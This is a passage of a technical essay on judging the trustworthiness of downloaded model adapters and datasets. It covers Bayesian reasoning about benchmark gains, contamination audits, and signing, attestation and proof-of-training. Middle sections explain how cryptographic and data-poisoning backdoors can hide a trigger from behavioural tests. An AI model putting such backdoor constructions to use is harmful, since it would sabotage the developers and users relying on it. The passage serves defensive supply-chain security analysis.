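This method requires several varied datasets from the same teacher, and a developer who downloads a single dataset may have no others. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such a trait from one student's adapter, without the training data. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences that the teacher had all the time, and left backdoors to later work.

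## When a benchmark gain should count against trust

A developer who finds a high-scoring adapter or dataset usually has to judge it by its score and a few facts about the uploader. A high score is a reason to adopt it, but can also be a reason for suspicion, because contaminated artifacts and those made to lure developers score highly too. Whether the gain should raise or lower trust depends on how often sound artifacts achieve such a gain compared with how often untrustworthy ones do.

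### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule combines these two frequencies with what the developer believed beforehand. In odds form:

odds after the gain = odds before the gain × (chance of the gain if untrustworthy / chance of the gain if sound)

The odds are the probability that the artifact is untrustworthy divided by the probability that it is sound. If the fraction in brackets is 1, the gain makes no difference to trust. A gain lowers trust only if the fraction is above 1, which means the gain is more likely to come from an untrustworthy artifact than from a sound one. A gain can be surprising without meeting this condition.

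A false score and a hidden backdoor are different faults, so the example uses three kinds of adapter. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 90% of the adapters for some task are sound, 9.9% are contaminated and 0.1% are malicious. A large gain is claimed for 1% of the sound adapters and 30% of each of the other kinds. The developer then tests the adapters with large claimed gains on private questions. The gain holds for every sound or malicious adapter, but for only one in 60 of the contaminated ones.

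To update the probabilities, the developer multiplies the starting share of each kind of adapter by the chance that such an adapter comes with a large claimed gain, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The probability that an adapter with a large claimed gain is sound is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0297 + 0.0003), or 23.1%.

| | Sound | Contaminated | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
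| Chance of a large claimed gain | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Probability after the claim | 23.1% | 76.2% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a large claimed gain that also holds on the private test | 1% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Probability after the private test | 91.9% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Based on the claim alone, contamination is the most likely explanation for the score. The private test makes the score credible, but by then the chance of sabotage has risen from one in 1,000 to about one in 33.

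Malicious and sound adapters both pass the private test, so the odds of malicious to sound stayed at 1 to 30. The test removed most of the contaminated candidates, which made the other two explanations more likely in the same proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that evidence generally supports a hypothesis in this way, by undermining its competitors.

The 3.1% figure depends heavily on how often malicious adapters show large gains. If they show them only 1% of the time, as sound adapters do, the chance of sabotage after the private test stays at its starting value of 0.1%, and the gain is almost no guide to sabotage. Attackers who try can produce gains much more often than that, since Wu and colleagues obtained a benchmark gain in all 30 of their poisoning experiments. But the attackers who put malware on Hugging Face in 2026 used the names of good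 models without improving any model.

The starting share of malicious adapters matters just as much. If one adapter in 100,000 were malicious, the chance after both steps would be 0.03%. The shares must also describe the adapters the developer is choosing from. Someone who looks only at adapters with large claimed gains can't count the gain as evidence again, because every candidate has one.

### When a gain is a warning

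Some circumstances make a sound artifact less likely to produce a benchmark gain, or an untrustworthy one more likely to. One is that no known method explains the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports on Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some answers so that the model produces more like them. Even random or incorrect rewards raised scores on familiar benchmarks, but only correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The paper also reports evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen benchmark questions before. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) concludes that training can help a model produce answers it remembers without making it better at unfamiliar problems.

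In that case the contamination was in the base model, so someone who fine-tuned it could have reported the false gain in good faith. The same tests gave similar results for Qwen3, and Qwen models are now the base of most new derivatives. An unexplained gain on a Qwen derivative is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the uploader. Even a gain with a good explanation doesn't rule out sabotage, since the correct examples in Wu and colleagues' poisoned datasets could explain the gains there.

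A gain that disappears on fresh questions is a clear reason to doubt the score, but a gain that survives is reassuring only if those questions differ enough from the originals. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that compares a model's accuracy on a benchmark's public questions with its accuracy on rewritten versions that need the same answer and reasoning. A model that has memorised the answer as well as the wording could do well on both. The audit can therefore put a bound on how much the exact wording raised the score, but it is much weaker evidence about contamination as a whole. In the invented example, if half of the contaminated adapters with large claimed gains kept them on such a test, contamination would still be the most likely explanation for a gain that survived, at 61%, and the adapter would have only a 37% chance of being sound.

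Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, changed the numbers in each question, and so the correct answer. They also made the model answer without writing out its reasoning, because a model that reasons may solve both versions, which would hide the fact that it had memorised one of them. Their method gives a contamination score from 0.5 (no evidence) to 1. The score can be read as a probability only if contaminated and clean models are equally common to begin with, so a developer who starts from other odds has to adjust it. A score of 0.9 multiplies the odds by nine. In the example, where about one model in ten is contaminated to begin with, that would mean about a 50% chance of contamination.

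A gain is also suspicious if it exceeds what the stated data and computing power could produce. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the scores of about 7,000 models to estimate how well a model can do after fine-tuning, given the computation used to train its base model. They set the limit at the score that 98% of models with the same computation do not exceed. For 10²⁴ operations, roughly what it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, the limit is 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark and 83% on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

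By definition, 2% of models cross the boundary, so crossing it proves nothing. On a hub with thousands of models, that makes dozens or hundreds. The boundary can also move. Boundaries fitted to older models held up well for newer ones on four of the six benchmarks, but mathematics scores kept improving. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH questions rose from 3% in 2022, when the data begin, to 94% in 2026. Developers should also compare only scores from the same test procedure, because changing the prompt or letting the model reason for longer can change a score a lot.

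A gain in general knowledge also needs more explaining than the same gain in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that before any fine-tuning, base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. A small fine-tune that adds ten points in mathematics may therefore have only brought out an ability that the base model already had. The explanation for a gain in knowledge can also be innocent, as with hesamation's 33-point gain on MMLU-Pro, which probably came from a base score that was too low.

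A related sign is a single benchmark score that stands out from a model's other scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in 90 leading models by predicting each model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from its score on an older test. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, which could mean that some had trained on its questions, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15). This check suits general models better than adapters, which people train to stand out on one task.

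Finally, a gain deserves more suspicion if the uploader profits from adoption and hides how the model was made. The false scores for Reflection 70B came from the founder of the startup that had supplied its training data. Secrecy alone is weak evidence because it is common even among popular models, and companies often withhold data for commercial or legal reasons. A visible profit motive also suggests exaggeration more than sabotage, since outsiders usually can't see why a saboteur wants a file to spread.

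These signs overlap, so a developer shouldn't count each one separately. Contamination alone often produces an unexplained gain that vanishes on fresh questions and exceeds the boundary.

### Picking the top scorer among many uploads

Developers usually choose an adapter to examine by sorting a list by score, or running a search like the one Kahana and colleagues built, and looking at the winner. The winner's score will usually be too high, even if nobody has done anything wrong, because some candidates were lucky on the test and luck helps a candidate win. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

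*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. It is 0.85 for three candidates and 2.04 for 30.

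Suppose the company in the database example tests 30 adapters on 500 questions and they score around 70%. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. If all the adapters are equally good, h² is 0 and the winner's score will be about 4 points too high, which is most of the five-point gain that attracted the developer. If real differences account for three quarters of the variance, σ is 4 and the winner's score will be about 2 points too high. Both overestimates are somewhat smaller in practice, because questions that are hard for one adapter tend to be hard for the others.

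The effect is large enough to matter on well-known leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, when it listed 173 models. Two models shared first place with 79.2%, which they estimated was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high.

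Keeping the questions private does not prevent this error, which comes from chance and not from anyone having seen the test. The developer can avoid it by using one set of questions to choose an adapter and another to measure its gain. The highest scorer may still be the best choice, but the second set gives a fairer estimate of its gain.

Choosing adapters by score also changes the odds of contamination and sabotage. With the invented shares, about 39 of 1,000 adapters would have a large claimed gain: nine sound, 30 contaminated and, on average, 0.3 malicious. A developer who picks at random has a 0.1% chance of getting a malicious adapter. Picking among the high scorers raises that chance to 0.8%, and also requiring the gain to be real raises it to 3.1%. If attackers are good at producing gains, developers who search more thoroughly for performance are more likely to pick a malicious adapter.

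Attackers can raise their chance of offering a large benchmark gain by training many versions of an adapter and uploading only the best. If each version independently has a 1% chance of a large gain, training 20 gives an 18% chance that at least one will have it. Honest uploaders can do the same, so it would help adopters to know how many versions an uploader tried.

### Weighing the gain against the possible loss

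A 3.1% chance of sabotage may be acceptable for one product and reckless for another. A simple rule is to adopt the artifact only if:

probability that the gain is real × value of the gain > probability of sabotage × loss from sabotage

The loss is the average harm if the artifact is malicious, including cases where the attacker never uses the backdoor. The rule leaves out the harm from adopting a contaminated adapter, which is mostly wasted effort.

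Suppose the five-point gain is worth $20,000 a year to the company. After the private test in the invented example, the gain has a 95% chance of being real, whether the adapter is sound or malicious. The company should adopt the adapter only if the expected loss from a malicious one is below about $620,000. If attackers produce large gains no more often than honest uploaders, the chance of sabotage falls to 0.1% and the limit rises to about $18 million. The decision therefore depends mainly on the chance of sabotage, which nobody knows, and a cautious company would use the higher estimate.

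The company has more control over how much damage a bad adapter could do. If the adapter's queries can only read a public product catalogue, it could do little damage, but if they can change payroll records, it could do a great deal. Running the queries through a database account with few permissions may therefore protect the company more than another week of testing.

Checking the weights also helps. In its main test, the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues caught 96% of malicious adapters and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. At those rates, an adapter that passes would have a 0.13% chance of being malicious instead of 3.1%, and the company could accept an expected loss of up to about $15 million. These figures would be too optimistic if the attacker had designed the adapter to evade the detector.

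The official model also carries some risk. If the company would otherwise use that model, the right-hand side of the rule should include only the risk that the adapter adds.

### Backdoors that tests of behaviour cannot find

More testing can't always reduce the probability of sabotage. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that no practical amount of testing will reveal. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few small details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves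 them.

The construction uses digital signatures. The attacker keeps a secret key that can sign any message and adds a small signature checker to the model. The checker contains the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. On almost every input the signature is invalid, and the original model decides. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an application and puts the signature in the other part. The checker then overrides the model's decision.

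Someone without the secret key cannot find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original unless they can forge a signature. The two models therefore get the same score on any benchmark the developer could assemble. Every test result is practically as likely from one model as from the other, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is practically 1 and testing doesn't change the odds that a model is backdoored.

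The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but cryptographers generally believe they do, and digital signatures depend on them. The proof also covers only testers with realistic computing power, because someone who could try every possible input would find the backdoor.

This result limits tests of behaviour, but someone who inspects the weights might notice the checking mechanism, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They prove a separate result for inspectors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. There, the attacker trains the model honestly and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

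That stronger result does not cover the pre-trained models on Hugging Face. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended it to language models with a technique for scrambling programs, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls these constructions far from practical. Inspecting the weights of a real adapter is therefore still worthwhile, even though it is not guaranteed to find every backdoor.

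An attacker who can only supply training data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that a model learns from examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns the attacker's rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

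Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's result concerns identifying a trigger from examples of it. A developer who has just downloaded a dataset has no such examples and may not suspect that there is a trigger. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a checking mechanism directly into the weights. In this one respect, a company that trains its own adapter on a stranger's data is safer than one that downloads a stranger's finished adapter.

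### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what happens when buyers can't judge quality, using the example of a used car market. The seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer does not. Good and bad cars sell at the same price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell, and the average quality of the cars on offer falls.

In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and an owner sells only if the price is at least the car's quality. At a price of 1, the cars for sale have qualities between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Buyers value each unit of quality at 1.5, so the average car for sale is worth 0.75 to them and they refuse to pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

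The market for adapters will not collapse in the same way. Adapters on a hub are usually free, and people share them as a hobby or to build a reputation, so a low price does not drive uploaders out. But uploaders have limited time, and the theory suggests they will spend it improving scores, which adopters can see. An uploader who spends a week checking the training data for poison gains little over one who doesn't, because adopters can't see whether anyone checked. Competition would then improve scores, but safety would depend on uploaders doing these checks for little reward.

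Akerlof describes several institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can stop buying. Brand names are a weaker remedy for backdoors because, while the owner of a lemon finds out when the car breaks down, the owner of a backdoored model may never find out and so has no reason to stop using the brand.

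*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose in such a market. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds, and each time could hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well it would cope with new cases. Some participants saw neither score, and others saw only the accuracy score.

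Seeing the accuracy helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling of their number, though it helped less when most systems were bad. Another group, who saw both scores in a market full of bad systems, avoided those systems but handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had handed over all of them.

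The experiment therefore supports using a score as a partial guide to hidden quality, and shows that people can also be too suspicious. But the systems were simulated, and no seller was raising a lemon's accuracy to attract buyers. An attacker who attaches a backdoor to a real gain does this, so the score no longer indicates the quality that buyers can't see.

### Honest progress and unknown uploaders

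Most large benchmark gains are probably real. Models have improved quickly for years, and the search by Kahana and colleagues showed that some of the best fine-tunes at any time come from little-known people. Even contamination may distort comparisons less than feared. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports an audit of 47 public models in which contamination raised scores fairly evenly, so the ranking seldom changed. But the audit found rare exceptions, and a developer who picks a model for its unusual lead is more likely than most to encounter one.

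Distrusting every large gain would also favour big publishers. If developers trusted high scores only from Google or Alibaba, they would ignore a better method from an unknown person. Akerlof noticed a similar unfairness in hiring. An employer who can't assess individual applicants may judge them by the average of their group, which gives members of that group less reason to improve. He also warned that institutions that solve the problem of trust can become concentrations of power.

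A company's fame is a poor substitute for evidence about its models. Large companies profit from adoption and often hide their training data, and luck will inflate the scores of some of their models too, so the same warning signs should apply to them. Because a well-known company has more to lose from being caught, it is fair to start from a lower probability of sabotage, but its models should still be tested.

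An unknown uploader can earn trust by doing things that a dishonest one would find difficult, such as letting an independent tester run the model on questions the uploader has never seen. The uploader can also name the base model, state how many versions they trained and report the tests on which the chosen version did worse. A polished model card is not enough, since the attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's.

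The most useful step an uploader can take is to publish the training data and a script that reproduces the gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of sound uploaders do this and only 1% of malicious ones. Among those who publish, the odds of malicious to sound would fall from 1 to 30 to 1 to 600. An adopter who runs the script also gets a fresh adapter, without anything the uploader wrote directly into the weights of the original. The remaining danger is poison in the data, which the adopter can at least search.

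A long record of good work under one name is also a reason to trust an uploader, who would lose that reputation if someone exposed a backdoor. Building such a record takes years, which is hard on honest newcomers. The time required deters most criminals, though it did not deter Jia Tan, the attacker behind the xz backdoor.

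## Signing, attestation and proof of training

Uploaders can also offer evidence of where a file came from and how they made it. This evidence ranges from a signature, which shows only who published the file, to a full release of data and code, which lets others repeat the training.

Suppose the uploader of the database adapter is willing to supply any of this evidence. The company still has to consider several dangers. Someone might replace the adapter with a malicious file after its release. The uploader might have planted a backdoor and lied about the training. Or the uploader might have trained honestly on a public dataset that somebody else had poisoned.

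### Signing a file

A developer who has saved an adapter's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, can detect any later change to the file. But Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a saved hash can't show whether the file was the right one to begin with. An attacker who can replace the adapter on its page can usually replace the hash printed beside it too.

A digital signature lets developers detect a replaced file, because an attacker without the uploader's private key can't produce a signature for the new file that verifies against the matching public key.

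The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard way of signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Covering the whole folder is useful for an adapter because a small configuration file usually names its base model, and an attacker who changed only that file could make the adapter load on top of a different model.

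Hashing an adapter of a few megabytes takes a fraction of a second. Hashing a 350 GB checkpoint, like the one Hu and colleagues adapted, would take about six minutes at a gigabyte per second. *Sentry* (2025) focuses on hashing because model files are so large.

The developer also has to know that the public key really belongs to the uploader. A company can buy a certificate from an authority that checks identities. It can also issue its own certificate, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this. Sigstore, a free service, spares uploaders from having to look after a permanent key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models:

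1. The uploader logs in through a service such as GitHub, which issues a token confirming their identity.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the key to the uploader's identity for about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
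4. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log called Rekor.
5. Months later, a developer can check that the signature fits the files, that the certificate names the right person, and that the signature dates from those ten minutes.

A transparency log is a list that people can add to but can't secretly edit. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains that depends on every entry. Changing an old entry would change this final hash. Proving that a signature is among a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, since log₂(10⁹) ≈ 30. A company can also watch the log for signatures made in its name without its permission, for example by a dishonest employee.

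The service has had flaws of its own. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* revealed that an attacker who stole one login token could forge signatures indefinitely. The flaw involved Ed25519, a common signature method. To check a signature (R, S), a program tests whether:

S × B = R + h × A

Here A is the signer's public key, B is a fixed public value, and h is a hash that depends on the signed message. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero, which makes h × A zero for every message. The message therefore drops out of the equation, and one fixed signature is valid for every file. A timestamp obtained for that signature during the original ten minutes also fits any file the attacker signs later. Chainguard, a security company, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Developers are protected only after they update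 the software they use to check signatures.

Signing would expose a replacement adapter, provided that the developer checks the signature and knows who should have signed it. Google (2025) claims that signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use would prevent most ways of compromising it. That is plausible for tampering between steps. But the malicious October release of LiteLLM carried the company's own signature, and a dishonest uploader can sign a backdoored adapter as easily as a clean one. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed it as Open-OSS, and only users who checked for OpenAI's signature would have noticed.

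### Recording how the file was made

Build provenance is a signed record of the source and process behind a file. One common format is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a SLSA record lists the code repository, the exact version of the code and the automated workflow that built the file. For the adapter, it would identify the training script and the job that ran it.

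Attestations helped investigators distinguish two batches of malicious releases after an attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer vision package, in December 2024. The first batch came from the project's own workflow and had valid attestations. The attacker uploaded the second batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no attestations. Requiring a valid attestation would therefore have stopped a user from installing the second batch but not the first.

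In-toto, a related system, requires the project's owner to sign a plan that lists each step, who may perform it and which files must match from one step to the next. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. Nesbitt argues that a rule requiring the release archive to match the public source would have exposed the xz backdoor.

A similar rule for the adapter could show that the uploader passed the filtered dataset to the training step unchanged, but not that the adapter came from that dataset. Other people can sometimes check ordinary software by recompiling it and getting an identical file, but repeated training runs often differ slightly. A hobbyist would also write the plan, hold all the keys and perform every step, so the signed records would still depend on one person's honesty.

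Software registries have also tried to make uploading safer. With "trusted publishing", a build service proves its identity to the registry for each release, so the project no longer keeps a permanent upload token that someone could steal. Hugging Face introduced this in June 2026 (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026), but the announcement doesn't mention any signature or attestation that adopters could check.

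Trusted publishing can also fail. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository's name could publish new versions of the packages linked to it. Nesbitt explains that this was possible because npm had linked each package to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID number. A model hub that lets a stranger take over a deleted account's name has the same weakness.

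### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a piece of software. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for details about AI models, such as their training datasets and intended use. If someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, a company with complete bills could search them for every model trained on it.

Few model cards contain enough information for that. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The table shows how often it could fill in particular fields.

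| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, which makes the bills look better than they are. Every bill got the full 20 points for required fields, such as a serial number, which contain no information about how the model was trained. However, the generator found no performance metrics for any of the models, even though many model cards include them, so some of the missing information is probably in the cards and the generator failed to read it.

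The highest score, 68.7, went to 269 models, many of them compressed copies of well-known models. A file can evidently have a thorough bill of materials even when an unknown third party has handled it.

The larger problem is that the uploader supplies most of the information in a bill of materials. A dishonest uploader could name a respected dataset, and the bill would make the claim look more official. Uploaders also supply most of the information in Hugging Face's ancestry fields. In May 2026 the site added a filter that hides all fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations. If the filter relies on those fields, a derivative will pass for a base model whenever its uploader names no base.

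Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that produces a signed bill of materials during training. The bill records hashes of the datasets and details of the computer, which makes honest mistakes less likely. But an uploader who controls that computer could alter the program that writes the bill.

### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed so that even the computer's owner can't change what happens inside. The chip hashes the program before it starts, then signs a statement about the program with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer.

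For the adapter, the statement would link the hashes of the training program, the base model, the dataset and the finished adapter. Outsiders could then check that this program had used this dataset to make this adapter. Erfan and colleagues mention AICert, which links the training settings, dataset hashes and resulting model in this way. Two similar research systems are Atlas, which also keeps a transparency log, and Laminator, which produces a card of verified facts about a model.

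An uploader could no longer train on one dataset and claim to have used another. They also couldn't edit the weights afterwards to add a backdoor, because the adapter's hash would change. The developer would still have to read the training program, because a program that adds a few hundred examples of its own would get a valid attestation. A program that adds nothing but trains on a poisoned dataset would get one too, because the hash identifies the dataset but doesn't show whether anyone has examined it.

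The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the protected area. An uploader who trained the adapter on a home graphics card would probably have to rent suitable hardware and train it again.

Some companies use hardware attestation for nearly the opposite purpose, to protect a model's owner from the people running it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a customer's computer gets access to confidential weights only after proving that it is running approved software. This check happens just before the customer uses the model, so it doesn't show how the model was trained. OPAQUE's public demonstration also used made-up evidence, not attestations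 from real chips.

### Checking the training itself

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. The simplest approach is to repeat some of the training.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an earlier method of this kind, called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves checkpoints W₀, W₁, … W_T during the run. With each, they record which examples they used to reach it and the optimizer state, a set of numbers that the training program carries from one step to the next. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the stated examples and gets a new set of weights, W′. The verifier accepts that part of the record if:

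distance between W′ᵢ₊₁ and Wᵢ₊₁ ≤ tolerance

The tolerance is necessary because processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which causes small rounding differences. Checking every part of the record means repeating the entire training run.

Repeating a large model's training run to verify it takes a lot of computation. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes roughly 700,000 hours on one H100 processor at 40% of its top speed. A verifier could reduce the work by checking only a sample. Suppose the trainer saved checkpoints that divide the run into 1,000 equal parts, and falsified the record for a tenth of them. Rerunning 44 randomly chosen parts would have about a 99% chance of finding a false one and would take 4.4% of the original computation. If the trainer falsified only one part, the same check would have a 4.4% chance of finding it.

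Spot checks are therefore good at catching someone who lied about most of the training, but poor at detecting a small amount of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with 250 documents, which could easily fit between two checkpoints. An attacker could also spread the documents through the whole run and hope that their effect on each part stays within the tolerance.

Small adapters take much less compute to check. Suppose the uploader of the database adapter trained it for an 8-billion-parameter model in three passes over 100,000 examples of about 300 tokens each. Repeating the training would take around three hours on one H100, so the developer could check the whole record rather than just a sample.

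Choi and colleagues add two checks. One requires the trainer to commit in advance to a random seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices in training. For a LoRA, the seed fixes the starting values of matrix A. Without this commitment, a trainer could pass off specially chosen numbers as random, as in one of the attacks Goldwasser and colleagues described. The commitment prevents this only if the trainer also cannot influence the seed.

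The other check relies on the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just trained on. The verifier can test a checkpoint on the examples supposedly used just before it was saved, and on similar examples from outside the training data. If the model does equally well on both sets, it probably never trained on the first. This takes far less compute than repeating the training.

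In experiments, Choi and colleagues' procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning. Attackers may find new ones. The memorisation check works better for examples the trainer claims to have used than for concealed ones, because the verifier has to know which text to try.

All these methods require the trainer to show somebody the checkpoints and the data, which companies may refuse to do for commercial reasons. A cryptographic proof could avoid this. The trainer would publish a proof that they had performed every step correctly on a particular dataset, and outsiders could check it without seeing the dataset or the weights. But the proof has to cover all the arithmetic, which is about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations even for the small adapter. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) called research on such proofs nascent and observed that developers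 instead tended to make general, unverifiable claims in model cards.

Even a perfect proof of training would not protect against poison in the declared dataset. It would show that the adapter came from that dataset, but the adapter would still have the backdoor.

### Publishing everything

A trainer can also publish the data, code and checkpoints so that anyone can examine them. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, does this for its language models. In its August 2026 newsletter, Ai2 (2026) says that besides the weights, it releases the training data, the proportions in which it mixed the data, checkpoints saved during training, and its evaluations.

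Ai2's release of its training data and intermediate checkpoints gives outsiders more ways to find a problem than any of the other methods. If someone discovers a trigger phrase, outsiders can search the training data for it. They can also test intermediate checkpoints to see when a behaviour first appeared, and train a small model without the suspicious documents. They can do all this years later, without asking Ai2 for permission.

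Hugging Face has roughly tripled Ai2's storage space, to nearly two petabytes. Downloading that much over a one-gigabit connection would take about six months, although nobody needs all of it to study one model. Most people also can't afford to repeat a large training run, so in practice users rely on the chance that someone with enough money and interest has checked it.

Even when the training data is fully released, developers may not know what to look for, and poisoned examples like those of Draganov and colleagues look harmless. Full release would still have made the contamination on the Open LLM Leaderboard easier to trace.

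Many uploaders can't publish their data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records has to keep them private, and a company may not have the right to redistribute text it licensed. A hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof would suit these uploaders better, because neither has to reveal the data.

### Who signs models, and who checks

Signing is the only one of these methods that large publishers have started to use routinely for models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. The catalogue's page for Meta's Llama 3.1 has a "Signed" badge. Users check NGC models against NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy of Llama, not that Meta did.

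IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OpenSSF specification, lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs adopting it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which could bring the NGC approach to a much larger site.

Hugging Face lets people sign the changes they make to a model, but in the 2022 snapshot that Jiang and colleagues examined, only 132 models (0.21%) had any signed changes. The share in 2026 is unclear, and signing a change is different from signing the finished files, as OpenSSF signatures do. In ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion changes. Almost all of these signatures used PGP, an older method, and only 0.02% used Sigstore or similar certificates.

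A signature protects only developers who check it. To verify a model from NGC, a developer has to install a tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a command. IBM's instructions are similar but give two different version numbers for the tool. These steps aren't hard, but the interviews and surveys suggest that few developers treat a model's origin as a priority. Nobody seems to have measured how many run these checks.

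Experience with software packages suggests that signature checks should be automatic. Nesbitt writes that RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, has an older signing system that people rarely use, and that its installer checks those signatures only if the user asks. An AI agent could check every signature if its instructions told it to.

### What governments ask for

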